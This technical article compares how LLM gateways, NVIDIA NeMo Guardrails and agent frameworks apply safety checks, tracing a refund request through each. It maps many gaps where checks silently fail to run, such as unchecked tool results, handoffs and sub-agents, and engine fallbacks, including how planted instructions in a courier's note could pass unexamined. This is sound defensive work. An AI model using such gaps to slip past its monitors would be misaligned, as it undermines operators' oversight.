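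The `stream_scope` setting restricts a guardrail to either streamed or non-streamed responses. An operator can use it to run a fast guardrail on streamed responses, where delay matters most, and a slower one on non-streamed responses. Because the caller chooses whether to stream, a guardrail limited to one kind of response needs a counterpart for the other. If the setting has an invalid value when LiteLLM starts, the gateway logs a warning and runs the guardrail on both kinds, which is the safer choice.

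The `logging_only` mode removes the delay. A background worker scans the request and the response after the call and records each verdict, including those that would have blocked the exchange. An operator can use this mode to test a new detector on real traffic and count its false alarms before letting it block anything. The operator can also block bad requests while only recording verdicts on responses, or the reverse.

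By default in this mode, LiteLLM skips the scan of the response if the scan of the request finds a violation or fails. The model has already answered by then, since nothing blocked the request, so the operator gets no verdict on how it responded to a suspicious prompt. Setting `logging_only_continue_on_input_failure` to true makes LiteLLM scan the response anyway. Presidio uses its own logging code and ignores the related setting that restricts observation to requests or responses, but it has an equivalent setting.

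In the paid edition, the mode can also depend on the client's user-agent header. LiteLLM's example enforces a check for most clients but only logs for Anthropic's command-line tool. Clients write this header themselves, so the setting can distinguish between cooperative applications but can't reliably enforce a rule that some callers want to avoid.

### Who chooses in other gateways

Portkey, AISIX and agentgateway are also open-source gateways. API7 develops AISIX, which reached version 1.0.0 on 4 September 2026, according to its release notes. Agentgateway runs as a standalone program or on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines.

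| Gateway | Who selects a guardrail | What happens to a guardrail that nobody selects | Can the caller change the selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Operator, administrator or caller | It does not run, with the possible exception of `logging_only` | Can add guardrails, but not drop default-on ones by omission |
| Portkey | Author of the request's configuration; workspace or organisation owner | It does not run | Yes, if the caller supplies the configuration, except for workspace and organisation guardrails |
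| AISIX | Operator, by attachment | It does not run | Only through the key and model it uses |
| agentgateway, standalone | Operator, for all models or one | Not applicable, since defining it also assigns it | Only through the model it uses |
| agentgateway on Kubernetes | Author of the most specific policy | It does not run | Only through the route or backend it uses |

Portkey is the most similar to LiteLLM. Operators list input and output guardrails in a configuration object that also controls retries and caching. An application can refer to a saved configuration or send one in a request header, as the security company NeuralTrust describes in its integration guide. If the application sends its own, the application's developer decides which guardrails run. Portkey's *Enforcing Workspace Level Guardrails* describes how a workspace owner can set a minimum by selecting guardrails that run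 on all of the workspace's requests. Portkey offers the same control for a whole organisation. It includes only basic guardrails in its Developer plan and reserves custom ones for Enterprise.

Envoy AI Gateway started without such controls. In a feature request, a user proposed adding prompt guards, with the rules either in the gateway's route definitions or in a new type of resource. Either design would let the operator choose which checks run.

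#### Attachments in AISIX

Operators choose which guardrails run in AISIX only by attaching them. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, they can attach a guardrail to the whole environment, a team or API key, a model, or a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If an administrator deletes the only model a guardrail covers, the attachment disappears and the guardrail stops running. AISIX treats this as a valid state, but it logs one warning and shows the guardrail as "Not attached" on the dashboard.

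A guardrail attached to a model applies only to requests that name that model. If the shop then puts the model in a group so that the gateway can balance traffic between several, requests to the group skip the check, even when AISIX forwards them to the same model. The operator has to attach the guardrail to the group as well, or to the environment, which covers both.

Wildcards have a similar pitfall. A guardrail attached to every model whose name begins with "openai/" stops covering a model when somebody adds an entry with its exact name, because the exact entry takes precedence and only its guardrails run.

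AISIX also handles long conversations better than LiteLLM's skip flags do. By default, its input check reads the whole conversation. Clients resend the history with each request, so one old message that matches a rule can block every later request in the session. The `latest_turn` setting limits the check to what follows the model's last message. For the shop, that is the customer's question on the first model call and the order record with the courier's note on the second, so each text is still checked once.

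The setting does not suit masking. If the customer's question contains a phone number, AISIX masks it on the first model call. The shop's framework still has the original question and sends it again on the second call as part of the history. AISIX does not check or mask it there, so the model receives the number. API7 recommends keeping the default for guardrails that mask personal data throughout a conversation.

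#### Merging and replacement in agentgateway

A preview version of agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails* describes a list of guardrails shared by all models in standalone agentgateway, to which each model can add its own. An older version of agentgateway's guide shows only lists for individual models, so operators of earlier releases may have to repeat the common checks for each model.

On Kubernetes, the more specific setting replaces the broader one. Suppose the shop's platform team sets a gateway-wide prompt guard that rejects credit card numbers, and the support team sets one on its own route to detect prompt injection. According to agentgateway's *Targeting and merging*, the gateway treats the prompt guard as a single unit and uses only the support team's version on that route. The route therefore no longer rejects card numbers, even though the support team meant to add a check.

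The platform team cannot prevent this within agentgateway. Traffic policies, such as those for authorisation, have an `Override` setting that lets a gateway-wide rule take precedence over more specific ones. That setting is invalid in the backend section of a policy, where prompt guards belong. The platform team therefore has to ensure that every more specific policy repeats the common checks, or use Kubernetes permissions to limit who can write such policies.

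Two policies can also set a prompt guard at the same level. The older one then takes precedence, but according to agentgateway, both may still have a status of accepted and attached. An operator who adds a new guard alongside an old one could therefore see a healthy status for a check that never runs.

Version 1.5 changed a related rule so that more checks can run. In version 1.4 and earlier, if a backend's own definition contained any AI setting, even just a model alias, the gateway discarded all the AI settings in the policy attached to that backend, including the prompt guard. Since version 1.5, the gateway merges the backend's and the policy's AI settings one by one. An old prompt guard that never ran can therefore start blocking requests after an upgrade.

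## NeMo Guardrails: one configuration, two engines

The gateways above attach checks to individual requests. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails also lets a developer write rules for how a whole conversation should go. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu et al., 2023) introduced the toolkit with a runtime inspired by dialogue management, the older technique of scripting a chatbot's turns.

NeMo Guardrails now has two engines that read the same configuration. These engines run checks and are unrelated to inference engines such as vLLM. They support different checks, and the recommended way of starting the toolkit picks one engine automatically, so reading the configuration is not enough to know which checks will run.

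### Rails and flows

NeMo Guardrails sorts its rails by when they run.

| Rail | When it runs | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the model call | Block a harmful question |
| Retrieval | After a search of a knowledge base | Mask personal data in a help article |
| Dialog | After the toolkit classifies the user's message | Ask for an order number first |
| Execution | Before and after a custom Python action | Check the amount in a refund action |
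| Tool | When the model requests a tool call, and when the result comes back | Reject a call to a tool the shop never declared |
| Output | After the model answers | Block a harmful answer |

Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. Execution and tool rails are easy to confuse. Execution rails cover actions that NeMo Guardrails runs, while tool rails cover calls that the model requests and the application's agent framework carries out.

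Developers write dialog rails in Colang, NVIDIA's language for describing the steps of a conversation. A script in Colang is a flow. This one, in Colang 1.0, asks for an order number:

```
define user ask order status
  "Where is my order?"
  "Has my parcel left yet?"

define bot ask order number
  "Could you give me the order number?"

define flow order status
  user ask order status
  bot ask order number
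```

When a customer writes "Any news on my parcel?", the toolkit turns the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches for similar examples. The closest examples belong to `ask order status`, so the flow asks for the order number even though the wording matches neither example. An input or output rail can also be a flow that calls the detector's function and, if the `RailOutcome` is a block, sends a refusal and stops.

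### A content-safety check on both sides

Suppose the shop puts NeMo Guardrails between its agent framework and the model, and wants a safety classifier to check both questions and answers. The configuration lists two models and two flows, and the shop adds any prompt template the classifier needs.

```yaml
models:
  - type: main              # writes the answers
    model: meta/llama-3.3-70b-instruct
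    engine: nim
  - type: content_safety    # the classifier
    model: nvidia/llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety
    engine: nim
rails:
  input:                    # the customer's question
    flows:
      - content safety check input $model=content_safety
  output:                   # the main model's answer
    flows:
      - content safety check output $model=content_safety
```

The `$model=` part connects each flow to the classifier. If the shop misspells the model type there, neither engine will load the configuration.

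On IORails, the newer engine, the question about order 4417 goes through these steps:

1. The shop's framework sends the customer's question and the definition of the lookup tool. The input rail sends the question to the classifier, which allows it.
2. The main model replies with a call to the lookup function and no text. IORails skips the output rail because there is no text to check, and returns the call to the framework.
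3. The framework runs the lookup and sends the conversation back with the order record. The input rail checks the customer's question again. It does not receive the record, because IORails supplies only the user's message to input rails.
4. The main model writes an answer. The output rail checks it, and the customer gets it.

If either rail blocks, IORails returns "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

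Both engines run output rails only on the final answer, so no output rail checks the reasoning that some models produce before answering. When the caller of IORails passes no generation options, IORails puts this reasoning at the start of the reply, and an application that displays the reply unchanged would show the customer unchecked text. When the caller passes options, IORails returns the reasoning in a separate field.

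The shop can also add two tool rails described in NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*. The `tool call validation` rail blocks a call to an undeclared tool or one whose arguments do not fit the tool's schema. The `tool result validation` rail blocks a result that does not match an earlier call in the same conversation. Both are structural checks. The first can confirm that 4417 is a well-formed order number but not that the order belongs to this customer. The second does not evaluate the text of the courier's note, so instructions hidden in it would pass.

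NVIDIA has since added checks on the contents of tool calls and results. The latest version of its *Rail Engine Support* lists flows that check a named tool's calls or results with a pattern, a logical expression or a safety model. The shop could use one of these flows to check the order record before the model reads it, but only on IORails.

### Which engine runs

LLMRails has more features. Unlike IORails, it runs Colang 1.0 and 2.x, keeps state between turns, and supports dialog, retrieval and execution rails as well as image checks. IORails calls each check's Python function directly instead of running a Colang flow. This is meant to reduce delay, though NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* gives no timings. IORails also adds a queue that limits simultaneous requests, and metrics that LLMRails lacks.

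The `Guardrails` class, a facade over both engines, selects IORails when all of these conditions hold:

- The application does not pass in its own model object.
- The configuration uses Colang 1.0.
- Its only rail sections are those for input, output, tools and detector settings.
- Every input and output flow compiles, which requires the right packages and model declarations.
- Each tool flow is in its proper section and appears only once.

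Otherwise the facade falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason. A developer can get the same reason before deployment by calling `IORails.unsupported_reason(config)`, which returns `None` if IORails can run the configuration.

| How the toolkit starts | Engine |
|---|---|
| `LLMRails(config)` | LLMRails |
| `Guardrails(config)` | IORails if possible, otherwise LLMRails |
| `Guardrails(config, require_iorails=True)` | IORails, or an error at startup |
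| `Guardrails(config, use_iorails=False)` | LLMRails |
| Bundled server | LLMRails |

Setting the environment variable `NEMO_GUARDRAILS_IORAILS_ENGINE=1` changes the first and last rows. It makes the name `LLMRails` refer to the facade, so code that appears to construct LLMRails may get IORails instead. NVIDIA still describes this method for the server as an early release.

NVIDIA states that configurations with dialog rails go to LLMRails, but the published conditions cover sections of the configuration and do not mention dialog flows kept in separate Colang files. A developer who depends on such flows can set `use_iorails=False` to ensure that LLMRails handles them.

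#### When a fallback loses a check

Falling back is harmless for most rails, because LLMRails runs every built-in input and output flow. Tool rails are the exception. NVIDIA's feature table marks tool validation as available on both engines, but its tool-calling guide and newest support matrix restrict it to IORails. According to the guide, if a developer mistypes the name of a tool flow, the configuration no longer qualifies for IORails, the facade falls back to LLMRails, and none of the tool rails run. The application still starts, with only a log warning, whereas a misspelled `$model=` stops it at startup.

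According to the newest matrix, the facade raises an error instead of falling back if the configuration contains the new per-tool checks. NVIDIA does not apply this exception to the two older structural rails.

The matrix also renames the tool rail sections from `tool_output` to `tool_call` and from `tool_input` to `tool_result`, and any unrecognised section triggers a fallback. Unless the new release translates the old names, an upgrade could disable tool rails in the same way as a typo. Setting `require_iorails=True` turns all these cases into startup errors.

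The fallback can also postpone an error. Suppose the shop configures Llama Guard but forgets to declare its model. IORails detects this when it compiles the rail, before any request arrives. But the failed compilation makes the facade fall back to LLMRails, which doesn't detect the missing model until a request reaches the rail. Missing Python packages have the same effect.

### From three safety checks to 59 flows

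IORails first appeared in version 0.21.0, which Gitpedia dates to 12 March 2026, and could run only content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection checks. Version 0.22.0 added streaming and support for reasoning models in May. The July 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* still listed only those three checks and tool validation. Version 0.24.0 added support for considerably more features.

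| On IORails | July 2026 | 0.24.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output flows | Content safety on both; topic control and jailbreak detection on input | 59 of the 78 built-in flows |
| Third-party detectors | None | Most |
| Masking | No | On the user's message and the model's answer |
| Checks without generation | Raise an error | Supported |
| Response with a log of the rails that ran | No | If the caller passes options |

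Of the 19 flows that IORails still could not run, 11 read conversation data that only Colang's runtime provides, such as retrieved documents, and 7 rewrite retrieved documents. The last is a local jailbreak check, and IORails cannot determine from its declaration which packages the check needs.

The July table still applies to many installations. According to pepy.tech, versions older than 0.24.0 made up at least 53% of downloads in the three months to late November 2026, although that figure includes downloads by automated test systems. The latest version by then was 0.25.0, released on 19 November.

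Upgrading to 0.24.0 can also change which engine the facade uses. In July, a configuration with a third-party masking rail ran on LLMRails because IORails did not support that rail. After the upgrade, the same configuration may run on IORails, where some settings have a different effect.

One of these settings is the list of rails in a request. A caller can name a single input rail in the generation options. If the list is non-empty, LLMRails runs every configured input rail, whereas IORails runs only the one named. If the shop's application has always sent `["content safety check input"]` and the configuration also contains a rail for prompt injection, moving to IORails would drop the prompt injection check from every request, with no error.

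The order of checks can also change, because IORails runs rails that rewrite text before rails that only check it. For example, the shop might list a pattern check that blocks card numbers, followed by a rail that masks them. If LLMRails follows that order, the pattern check runs on the original number and blocks the message. IORails runs the mask first, so the pattern check may find nothing and let the masked message through. That may be acceptable, but it differs from the policy the shop wrote.

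### Manifests

IORails can run so many flows because version 0.24.0 gave each built-in rail a manifest, a Python declaration of what the rail needs and does. NVIDIA's *Rail Manifest Reference* lists the fields. A manifest specifies the function to call and the text to pass to it, such as the user's message. If the rail can edit text, the manifest also specifies which text the edit replaces. IORails compares each manifest with what it can supply, so NVIDIA can add a rail without changing the engine.

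The toolkit can read a manifest without importing the detector's packages, so an operator can list the available rails on a machine where most detectors are not installed. But the catalogue includes only NVIDIA's built-in rails, so a check that the operator writes as a custom action still needs LLMRails.

Manifests also record whether a rail sends user messages, model answers or retrieved documents to a remote service, which helps operators who must keep customers' data on their own servers. The listed validation checks catch duplicate names and undeclared actions, but they do not compare the privacy fields with what the code does. NVIDIA leaves it to the rail's author to keep those fields accurate, so operators with strict requirements should also monitor the rail's network traffic.

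### Running the rails alone

An application that calls its model outside NeMo Guardrails can still use the rails through `check()` or its asynchronous version, `check_async()`, neither of which calls the main model. By default, user messages trigger input rails, assistant messages trigger output rails, and a conversation with both kinds of message triggers both kinds of rail. Each method returns a status of `PASSED`, `MODIFIED` or `BLOCKED`, along with the resulting text.

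NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* gives several cases in which `PASSED` means less than it seems to:

- The conversation has no user or assistant messages, or the caller passes an empty list of rail types. No rail runs.
- The caller asks IORails for output rails, but the messages contain no assistant text. IORails skips the rails.
- Both directions run, and a rail masks only the user's message. The result describes the assistant's text, which has not changed.

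In the last case, the shop would never learn that the customer's phone number needed masking. It can avoid this by checking the question and the answer in separate calls.

According to the same guide, neither method runs tool rails, although the newest support matrix lists separate checks for tool calls and results. The synchronous `check()` also produces no traces or metrics on IORails, so a dashboard would undercount checks in an application that calls `check()`.

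### Checks inside a LangChain agent

`GuardrailsMiddleware` connects the rails to agents built with LangChain. It runs input rails before every model call and output rails after every response, including responses in the middle of a task. When an output rail blocks a response, the middleware replaces it with a refusal that contains no tool calls, so the agent stops without executing any tool calls from the original response.

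However, the rails check only the text of messages. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* includes among its limitations that the rails do not check the arguments of tool calls, which are in another field, or the results that tools return. On the shop's second model call, the input rail checks "Where is order 4417?" again and ignores the courier's note, which is the new text. Adding tool rails to the configuration would not help, because the middleware uses `check_async()`, which does not run them.

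NVIDIA recommends output rails as a safety net because they at least check the model's final text. However, some of these rails wrongly flag the empty text of a message that contains only a tool call. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn output rails off, which also removes the check on the final text.

An earlier version of the middleware silently dropped the sanitised text when a rail returned `MODIFIED`. If a rail masked a customer's phone number, the agent would presumably have continued with the original message. The middleware now replaces the last user message or the last model message with the rail's version. NVIDIA lists this fix in the notes for 0.21.0, the same release that introduced the middleware, so the fault may have existed only in development versions. A test with a harmful message would miss this fault because blocking takes a different path, so a test of masking has to inspect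 the text that reaches the model.

### What a policy language adds

A hook in a gateway usually sends one request to a detector and waits for a verdict. A Colang flow can also depend on earlier turns and decide what the assistant says next. For example, the shop could script a returns process that asks for an order number and then a reason before offering a refund. Its staff could review that script without understanding the model or the detector.

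Dialog rails depend on how the toolkit interprets a message, and a misclassified message may lead to the wrong flow. The shop should therefore still enforce its refund limits in the refund function.

IORails runs most of the built-in rails without Colang, so Colang adds little for ordinary checks on questions and answers. An operator who needs only those checks can reasonably use either engine, but should choose one explicitly. `require_iorails=True` suits a configuration with tool rails, and `use_iorails=False` suits one with dialog flows or a customised refusal, since IORails always uses its own refusal wording.

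The application can see which rails ran on a request by asking for `log.activated_rails` in the generation options and comparing the names with the configuration. Both engines return this log for ordinary responses but not for streamed ones.

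## Guardrails inside agent frameworks

An agent framework carries out the model's tool calls, so a guardrail in the framework can stop an action such as a refund before it happens. But many applications split work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. One agent can pass the whole conversation to another (a handoff), or call another agent as a tool and wait for the answer. A guardrail attached to the first agent may not cover the second.

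### Guardrail types in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK has three types of guardrail. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives each a different scope within a run, which starts when the application passes in a message and normally ends with the final answer:

- Input guardrails check the run's input, but only those of the first agent run.
- Output guardrails check the final answer, but only those of the agent that writes it run.
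- Tool guardrails check the arguments or the result of the function tool they belong to, whichever agent calls it.

Input and output guardrails can act only by triggering a tripwire, which stops the run. By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent may already have called a tool when the tripwire fires. A tool guardrail can allow a tool call or its result, reject it with a message, or stop the run. If it rejects a call, the SDK skips the tool and gives the model the message, so the agent can continue, for example by asking the customer for a valid order number. If it rejects a result, the message replaces the result. A tool guardrail cannot correct an argument and then let the call proceed.

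According to OpenAI's Python documentation from April 2026, tool guardrails do not cover hosted tools (such as web search, file search and the code interpreter) or built-in execution tools (such as the shell and the patch tool), none of which are function tools. They also do not cover handoffs. The SDK presents a handoff to the model as something like a function tool but processes it separately, according to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the JavaScript guide. The `as_tool()` method, which turns an agent into a tool, has no direct option for tool guardrails.

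Arcjet, a security company that reviewed OpenAI's documentation in September 2026, reports that tool guardrails can now also cover tools from a local MCP server if the developer configures them there. They still do not cover hosted MCP tools, so whether a guardrail can check a tool can depend on how the developer connects it.

OpenAI recommends approvals for shell commands and other sensitive actions. When a tool requires approval, the SDK pauses the run before the call and returns the pending action to the application, which approves or rejects it and resumes the run. Approvals also work after a handoff and inside an agent that another agent calls as a tool. A person or a policy can make the decision, so developers can use code to inspect each shell command before it runs, even though tool guardrails do not cover the shell.

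In OpenAI's JavaScript guide from March 2026, an example meant to block maths homework triggers the tripwire when the classifier's homework flag is false. It would block ordinary customer questions and let homework through. The Japanese edition had the same error in May. The November guide has the correct comparison, but even that code treats a missing classification as a pass.

### A refund that passes through three agents

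Suppose the shop replaces its single assistant with three agents. A triage agent reads new messages and hands refund requests to a refund agent. The refund agent has two function tools, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund. It can also call a policy agent, which the shop has turned into a tool with `as_tool()`. The policy agent searches the returns policy with OpenAI's hosted file search.

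The triage and refund agents each have an input guardrail and an output guardrail, but the policy agent has none. Both function tools have guardrails on their arguments and results. A customer writes, "Order 4417 arrived broken. Can I have my money back?"

| Step | Message or call | Does a guardrail check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's message reaches the triage agent | Yes, the triage agent's input guardrail |
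| 2 | The triage agent hands the conversation to the refund agent | No |
| 3 | The refund agent looks up order 4417 | Yes, a tool guardrail |
| 4 | The order record comes back with the courier's note | Yes, a tool guardrail |
| 5 | The refund agent asks the policy agent about broken goods | No |
| 6 | The policy agent searches the returns policy | No |
| 7 | The policy agent's answer goes back to the refund agent | No |
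| 8 | The refund agent calls the refund function | Yes, a tool guardrail |
| 9 | The refund function returns a confirmation | Yes, a tool guardrail |
| 10 | The refund agent writes the final answer | Yes, the refund agent's output guardrail |

Step 8 matters most because the refund is hard to undo. Its guardrail runs on every call to the refund function, whatever happened earlier in the run. An input guardrail cannot replace it. Arcjet describes teams that add an input guardrail and then wonder why a refund tool still ran. The guardrail had screened only the customer's text, and nothing had authorised the refund.

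Steps 5 to 7 are the largest gap. Instructions planted in a policy document could reach the refund agent through the policy agent's answer without any check. The shop can close part of this gap by writing an ordinary function tool that starts a separate run of the policy agent. Tool guardrails would then check the question and the answer. The policy agent would also be the first and last agent in its own run, so any input and output guardrails it had would take effect. The file search inside that run would still have no tool guardrail.

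The triage agent's output guardrail and the refund agent's input guardrail never ran, although the shop had configured both. If the triage agent answers a question itself, its output guardrail runs. If the application sends the customer's next message straight to the refund agent, that agent's input guardrail runs and the triage agent's does not. To check every answer, the shop therefore has to put the check on every agent that can give one. The Python SDK's run configuration can also hold input and output guardrails for the whole run, but these cover only the initial input and the final answer.

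An upgrade can also change what the second agent receives. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 of the Python SDK put the earlier conversation into a single assistant message at each handoff, and version 0.7.0 made this optional and turned it off by default. With the 0.6 default, a gateway guardrail that reads only user messages could have missed the customer's words, because they reached the refund agent's model inside an assistant message.

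### LangChain's middleware

LangChain calls its guardrail mechanism middleware: code that the framework runs at fixed points in the agent's loop. LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists six hooks.

| Hook | When it runs |
|---|---|
| `before_agent`, `after_agent` | Once per invocation, at the start and the end |
| `before_model`, `after_model` | Before and after every model call |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around every model call |
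| `wrap_tool_call` | Around every tool call |

A check in `before_model` runs again before the shop's second model call. The order record is already in the conversation by then, so the check can read the courier's note. An input guardrail in the OpenAI SDK does not run at this point, so the shop needs a tool guardrail instead. The two wrapping hooks control the call itself. For example, code in `wrap_tool_call` can run the tool, block it or retry it.

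The order of the middleware list affects what each check receives. Hooks that run before a step run in list order, and hooks that run after a step run in reverse order. Suppose the shop lists a mask for phone numbers first and a logger second, and both act before and after each model call. The logger records the customer's question after masking but the model's answer before masking. The shop can avoid this by splitting the logger in two, with the question logger listed after the mask and the answer logger listed before it.

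LangChain's *Guardrails* includes a sample keyword filter that runs at the right time, in `before_agent`, but reads the wrong message, the first in the conversation. If the application keeps the history between turns, the filter would recheck the user's opening message on every turn and never read the later ones. Reading the latest user message instead would fix this.

#### What the built-in checks scan

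LangChain includes middleware for personal data and for human approval. These are the Python defaults in November 2026:

| Part of the conversation | `PIIMiddleware` | `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Scans it before the model call | No check |
| Model's text | No check unless `apply_to_output` is on | No check |
| Tool call | No check by default | Pauses it if the developer listed the tool |
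| Tool result | No check unless `apply_to_tool_results` is on | No check |

The personal-data middleware redacts what it finds by default, but can instead mask part of the value, replace it with a hash or raise an error. Its built-in types are email addresses, credit card numbers, IP addresses, MAC addresses and URLs. The delivery address in the shop's order record would reach the model because the middleware skips tool results by default and postal addresses are not a built-in type. To detect it, the shop would have to turn on `apply_to_tool_results` and supply its own detector.

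LangChain's JavaScript library has a redaction middleware that replaces a social security number with a placeholder before the model call, then restores the real number when the agent runs a tool. This keeps the number from the model provider, but LangChain warns that personal data may remain in logs, saved conversations and the final answer.

The approval middleware uses a list of tool names to decide which tools need approval. In LangChain's example, sending an email and deleting a database need approval, but searching does not. Tools missing from the list run without approval, so a developer who adds or renames a tool has to update the list.

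LangChain's documentation also includes an example that combines a keyword filter, redaction of email addresses in input and output, approval for sending emails, and a model that judges the final answer. None of these checks inspects the search tool's results before the agent's model reads them, although search results are a common route for prompt injection. NVIDIA's NeMo middleware does not fill this gap either.

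### Whether sub-agents inherit a check

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Microsoft's Agent Framework have hooks at similar points. The frameworks differ more in whether a hook on one agent also applies to other agents.

| Framework | Hooks | What a hook may change | Do other agents inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Initial input, final output, before and after function tools | Can stop the run; tool guardrails can also skip a call or replace its result | No, but a tool keeps its guardrails whichever agent calls it |
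| LangChain | Start and end of the agent, every model call, every tool call | Conversation state, model requests and responses, tool calls; can end the run early | No, each agent has its own middleware list |
| Google ADK | Before and after agents, model calls and tool calls | The context passed to a step; can also replace the step with a result | Yes for plugins, no for callbacks |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Around agent runs, model calls and function calls | Messages, function arguments and results; can end the run early | No, but agents can share a checked model client |

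In ADK, a developer attaches a callback to one agent and a plugin to the runner, which executes all the agents. Google's *Plugins* states that a plugin applies to every agent, tool and model call the runner manages, and recommends plugins over callbacks for security guardrails. If the shop built its three agents in ADK, one plugin could check the model calls of both the triage and refund agents, with no extra configuration after a handoff.

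ADK runs plugins in order. When one returns a value, ADK skips the later plugins, the agent's own callback and the step itself. If the shop registers a caching plugin before its guardrail plugin, the guardrail's check before the model call does not run when the cache has an answer. Listing the guardrail first solves this, but an operator who loads the guardrail from the command line cannot put it first, because ADK places command-line plugins after the application's own.

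ADK's example plugin counts agent runs and model calls. An operator can use similar code to test whether an agent inherits plugins in an unusual setup, such as when it is wrapped as a tool. If the count does not rise when the wrapped agent calls its model, a guardrail plugin in the same place would miss the call too.

Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes hooks for a whole agent or for a single run. Single-run hooks add to the agent's own hooks. Microsoft's sample security check runs once per agent run and searches the last incoming message for "password" or "secret", so it would not read a password that a tool returned later in the run. Chat middleware can read it because it runs before every model call, including those that send tool results back.

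In the .NET version, developers can check model calls by attaching chat middleware to the client that connects to the model, before they create an agent. Agents built on the same client then share the check, but a new agent with a separate client would not have it. Function calls need their own middleware on each agent.

### The checkpoint most frameworks share

*AgentDoG 1.5* reports a survey of popular open-source and closed-source agent frameworks, which found that the hooks available to developers "vary significantly across implementations", but that prevalent frameworks have one just before the final reply. The paper gives no count of frameworks or list of their hooks. For the shared hook, it cites documentation from OpenAI and from two open-source agents, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. The four frameworks in the table fit this pattern, since all allow a check on the final answer but differ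 in what else they cover.

The paper's guard model runs at this point partly for compatibility and partly for speed. A long task may involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and the total delay from checking each one depends on the detector. On ClawSafety, one of the paper's benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter guard model generated about 409 tokens per decision at roughly 0.021 seconds per token, or almost nine seconds per verdict. Over 30 tool calls, that would add more than four minutes. Llama Guard 3 generated about three tokens in roughly a tenth of a second, which would add around three seconds over 30 calls. Speed is therefore a good reason not to run this guard model on every tool call, but a weak reason to leave tool calls unchecked.

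The researchers tested the final check on an OpenClaw agent and counted unsafe replies that still reached the user.

| Benchmark | No guardrail | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, prompt theft cases | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The AgentHazard result is the strongest evidence for the guard model because that test has the most cases and Llama Guard blocked none of the unsafe replies. However, these figures show how the final check performs under favourable conditions, because the researchers kept only cases in which blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. They excluded many CIK-Bench attacks because the agent had already done the damage through a tool. The paper recommends adding permission rules, selective checks on tool calls,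 and human approval for high-risk actions.

### One agent or the whole run

OpenAI attaches guardrails to agents because different agents need different checks, and keeping an agent's checks next to its definition makes the code easier to read. The shop's refund agent needs a limit on amounts, which would be irrelevant to the policy agent. If the shop masked phone numbers in every agent's messages, an agent that arranges deliveries could not give the courier the customer's number.

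The main argument for enforcing guardrails across the whole run is that the developer does not fully control which agents a run passes through. In the shop, the triage agent's model controls whether a handoff happens, and therefore which output guardrail runs. Text also moves between agents, so a courier's note that enters the conversation through one agent's tool may later reach another agent that has no check for it. A check on the whole run also covers a fourth agent added later, even if nobody remembers to configure a check for that agent.

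OpenAI's material uses both approaches. In an example for a private equity firm, OpenAI combines specialist agents and handoffs with a central policy that developers install as a package. According to OpenAI, the agent class in its separate OpenAI Guardrails library runs the prompt-injection check before and after each tool call, and runs the other checks on the agent's input and output.

Applying a check to the whole run makes more sense when the check does not depend on an agent's task, as with detecting prompt injection or leaked passwords. Rules about particular actions are better suited to local checks, usually on the tool rather than the agent. For example, a refund limit on the refund function applies to every agent that uses the function, including any the shop builds later.

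ADK supports this division directly, with plugins for the shared checks and callbacks for the local ones. In LangChain or Microsoft's framework, the shop can create every agent through one function that always adds the same middleware. In any of these frameworks, the shop can also send all the agents' model calls through a gateway. A default-on guardrail there covers the agents before and after a handoff, but it cannot stop a tool that the framework has started to run.

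## Checks that run during generation

A check that finishes before the model starts adds its whole running time to the customer's wait. Suppose the shop's detector takes 0.4 seconds and its model takes 3 seconds to answer. The customer waits 3.4 seconds if they run one after the other, and 3 seconds if they start together and the framework holds the answer until both finish. With streaming, the customer waits only for the first words. If these would normally appear after 0.5 seconds, running the check first delays them to 0.9 seconds.

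When the check runs during generation, the model also works on requests that the guardrail then rejects. If the shop's guardrail blocks 1% of messages, the shop wastes roughly 1% of its model calls, which most operators would accept. But by the time the guardrail rejects a request, the prompt may have reached an outside provider, the customer may have read part of the answer, or the agent may have run a tool.

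| Design | What can happen before the verdict | What a block still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, parallel (default) | Model calls and tool calls | The rest of the run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, blocking | Nothing | The whole run |
| LiteLLM `during_call` | The model call | Delivery of the response |
| NeMo Guardrails, speculative generation | The model call | Delivery of the response |

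### Parallel and blocking checks in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the model by default, which matters most when a tool acts before the guardrail finishes. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that breaks the shop's rules, and the input guardrail needs 1.5 seconds to recognise this. The model requests the refund after 0.8 seconds, and the refund function, which has no guardrail of its own, finishes 0.3 seconds later. The tripwire fires 0.4 seconds after the refund has been paid. The SDK then raises an exception and the customer gets an error message, so the shop may record the request as blocked even though it paid the refund.

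Early users of the SDK objected to this. In March 2025, rach (2025) opened pull request 394, *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, to make the agent wait for the guardrail. The example was an agent with file system access that might delete a file before a guardrail against deletion stopped it. A maintainer closed the pull request on 1 April and replied that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run the check in ordinary Python code before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer cited latency, because the agent has already made progress by the time the guardrail passes.

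That workaround is sound, but it helps only developers who know they need it. Another user later reported that, in version 0.1.0, tools still ran after the guardrail had correctly raised its exception. This is worse than the race rach described, because the application had already received the signal that the run was over.

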